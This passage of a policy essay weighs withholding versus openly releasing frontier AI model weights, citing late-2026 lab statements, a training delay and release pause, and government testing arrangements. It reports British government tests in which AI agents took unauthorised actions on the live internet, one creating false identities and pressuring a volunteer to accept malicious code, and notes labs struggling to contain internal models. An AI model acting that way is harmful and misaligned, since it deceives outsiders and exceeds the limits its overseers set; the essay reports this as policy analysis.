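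The two forecasts differ most over how much a research lead is worth, and evidence from inside the labs could narrow that disagreement. Until it does, the permanence of open release is a reason to withhold the strongest models. A company that withholds weights in 2027 can still publish them in 2028 if the faster forecast proves wrong, but one that publishes them in 2027 cannot take them back if that forecast proves right. A company that waits would lose some users, though it could win many of them back with a better model, since users of open models have often switched quickly.

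### What developers held back in November 2026

By late 2026 some of the pressure to withhold models came from inside the companies. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders believed they could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models for their own use.

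OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

Six days later Amodei announced several limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably behave as its developers intend). It would release no new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable AI. Amodei said no particular incident had led to the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue.

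The training delay by itself may change little, since the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The pause in releases matters more to foreign customers, who will have only Anthropic's existing models for an unknown time. No official ordered the pause, so a promise from the US government to keep American AI available would not have prevented it.

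The August framework's 30-day review takes place before a release, so a model that a company never intends to release may never go through it. The September accord also covers training, but leaves enforcement to the companies. If the strongest models stay inside the labs, the government's main arrangement for testing models could miss the ones it most needs to test.

### What advocates of release can answer

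Advocates can cite Anthropic's admission that a model kept internal is not necessarily safe. Nextgov reports that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 British government test runs. One agent created false identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code, but he refused. The results show that a model can reach outsiders without being released. They don't show how often this would happen in normal use, because the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

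Internal models also get less outside scrutiny. According to the July open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), openness lets many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. A company that alone holds a very capable model decides what to do with it while customers, rivals and most of the public know little about it. This secrecy is a good argument for outside testing and for telling the public more, but it does not require publishing weights, because a company can give independent testers access without giving it to everyone.

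Another answer is the familiar suspicion that the leading closed labs want safety rules in order to hold back their competitors. This is reasonable when a company asks for limits on other companies' open models. It explains less when a company such as Anthropic stops releasing its own new models, because the company loses sales, though it can still sell its older ones.

The strongest practical answer is that American companies could publish far more of their less capable models while withholding their best. Most of the customers Washington hopes to win from Qwen want models such as a small one for sorting forms, or a larger one no more dangerous than GLM-5.3. Neither the forecasts nor the employees' fears give a reason to withhold models like these.

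Advocates can also point out that American restraint does not bind Chinese developers. Open models trail closed ones by a few months. If American companies paused new releases for longer than that and Chinese developers kept their pace, anyone might be able to download a model as good as the best one Anthropic sold to foreign customers. Anthropic might still have sound reasons to keep its stronger internal models private, but publishing a model only as capable as those it already sold would add little danger.
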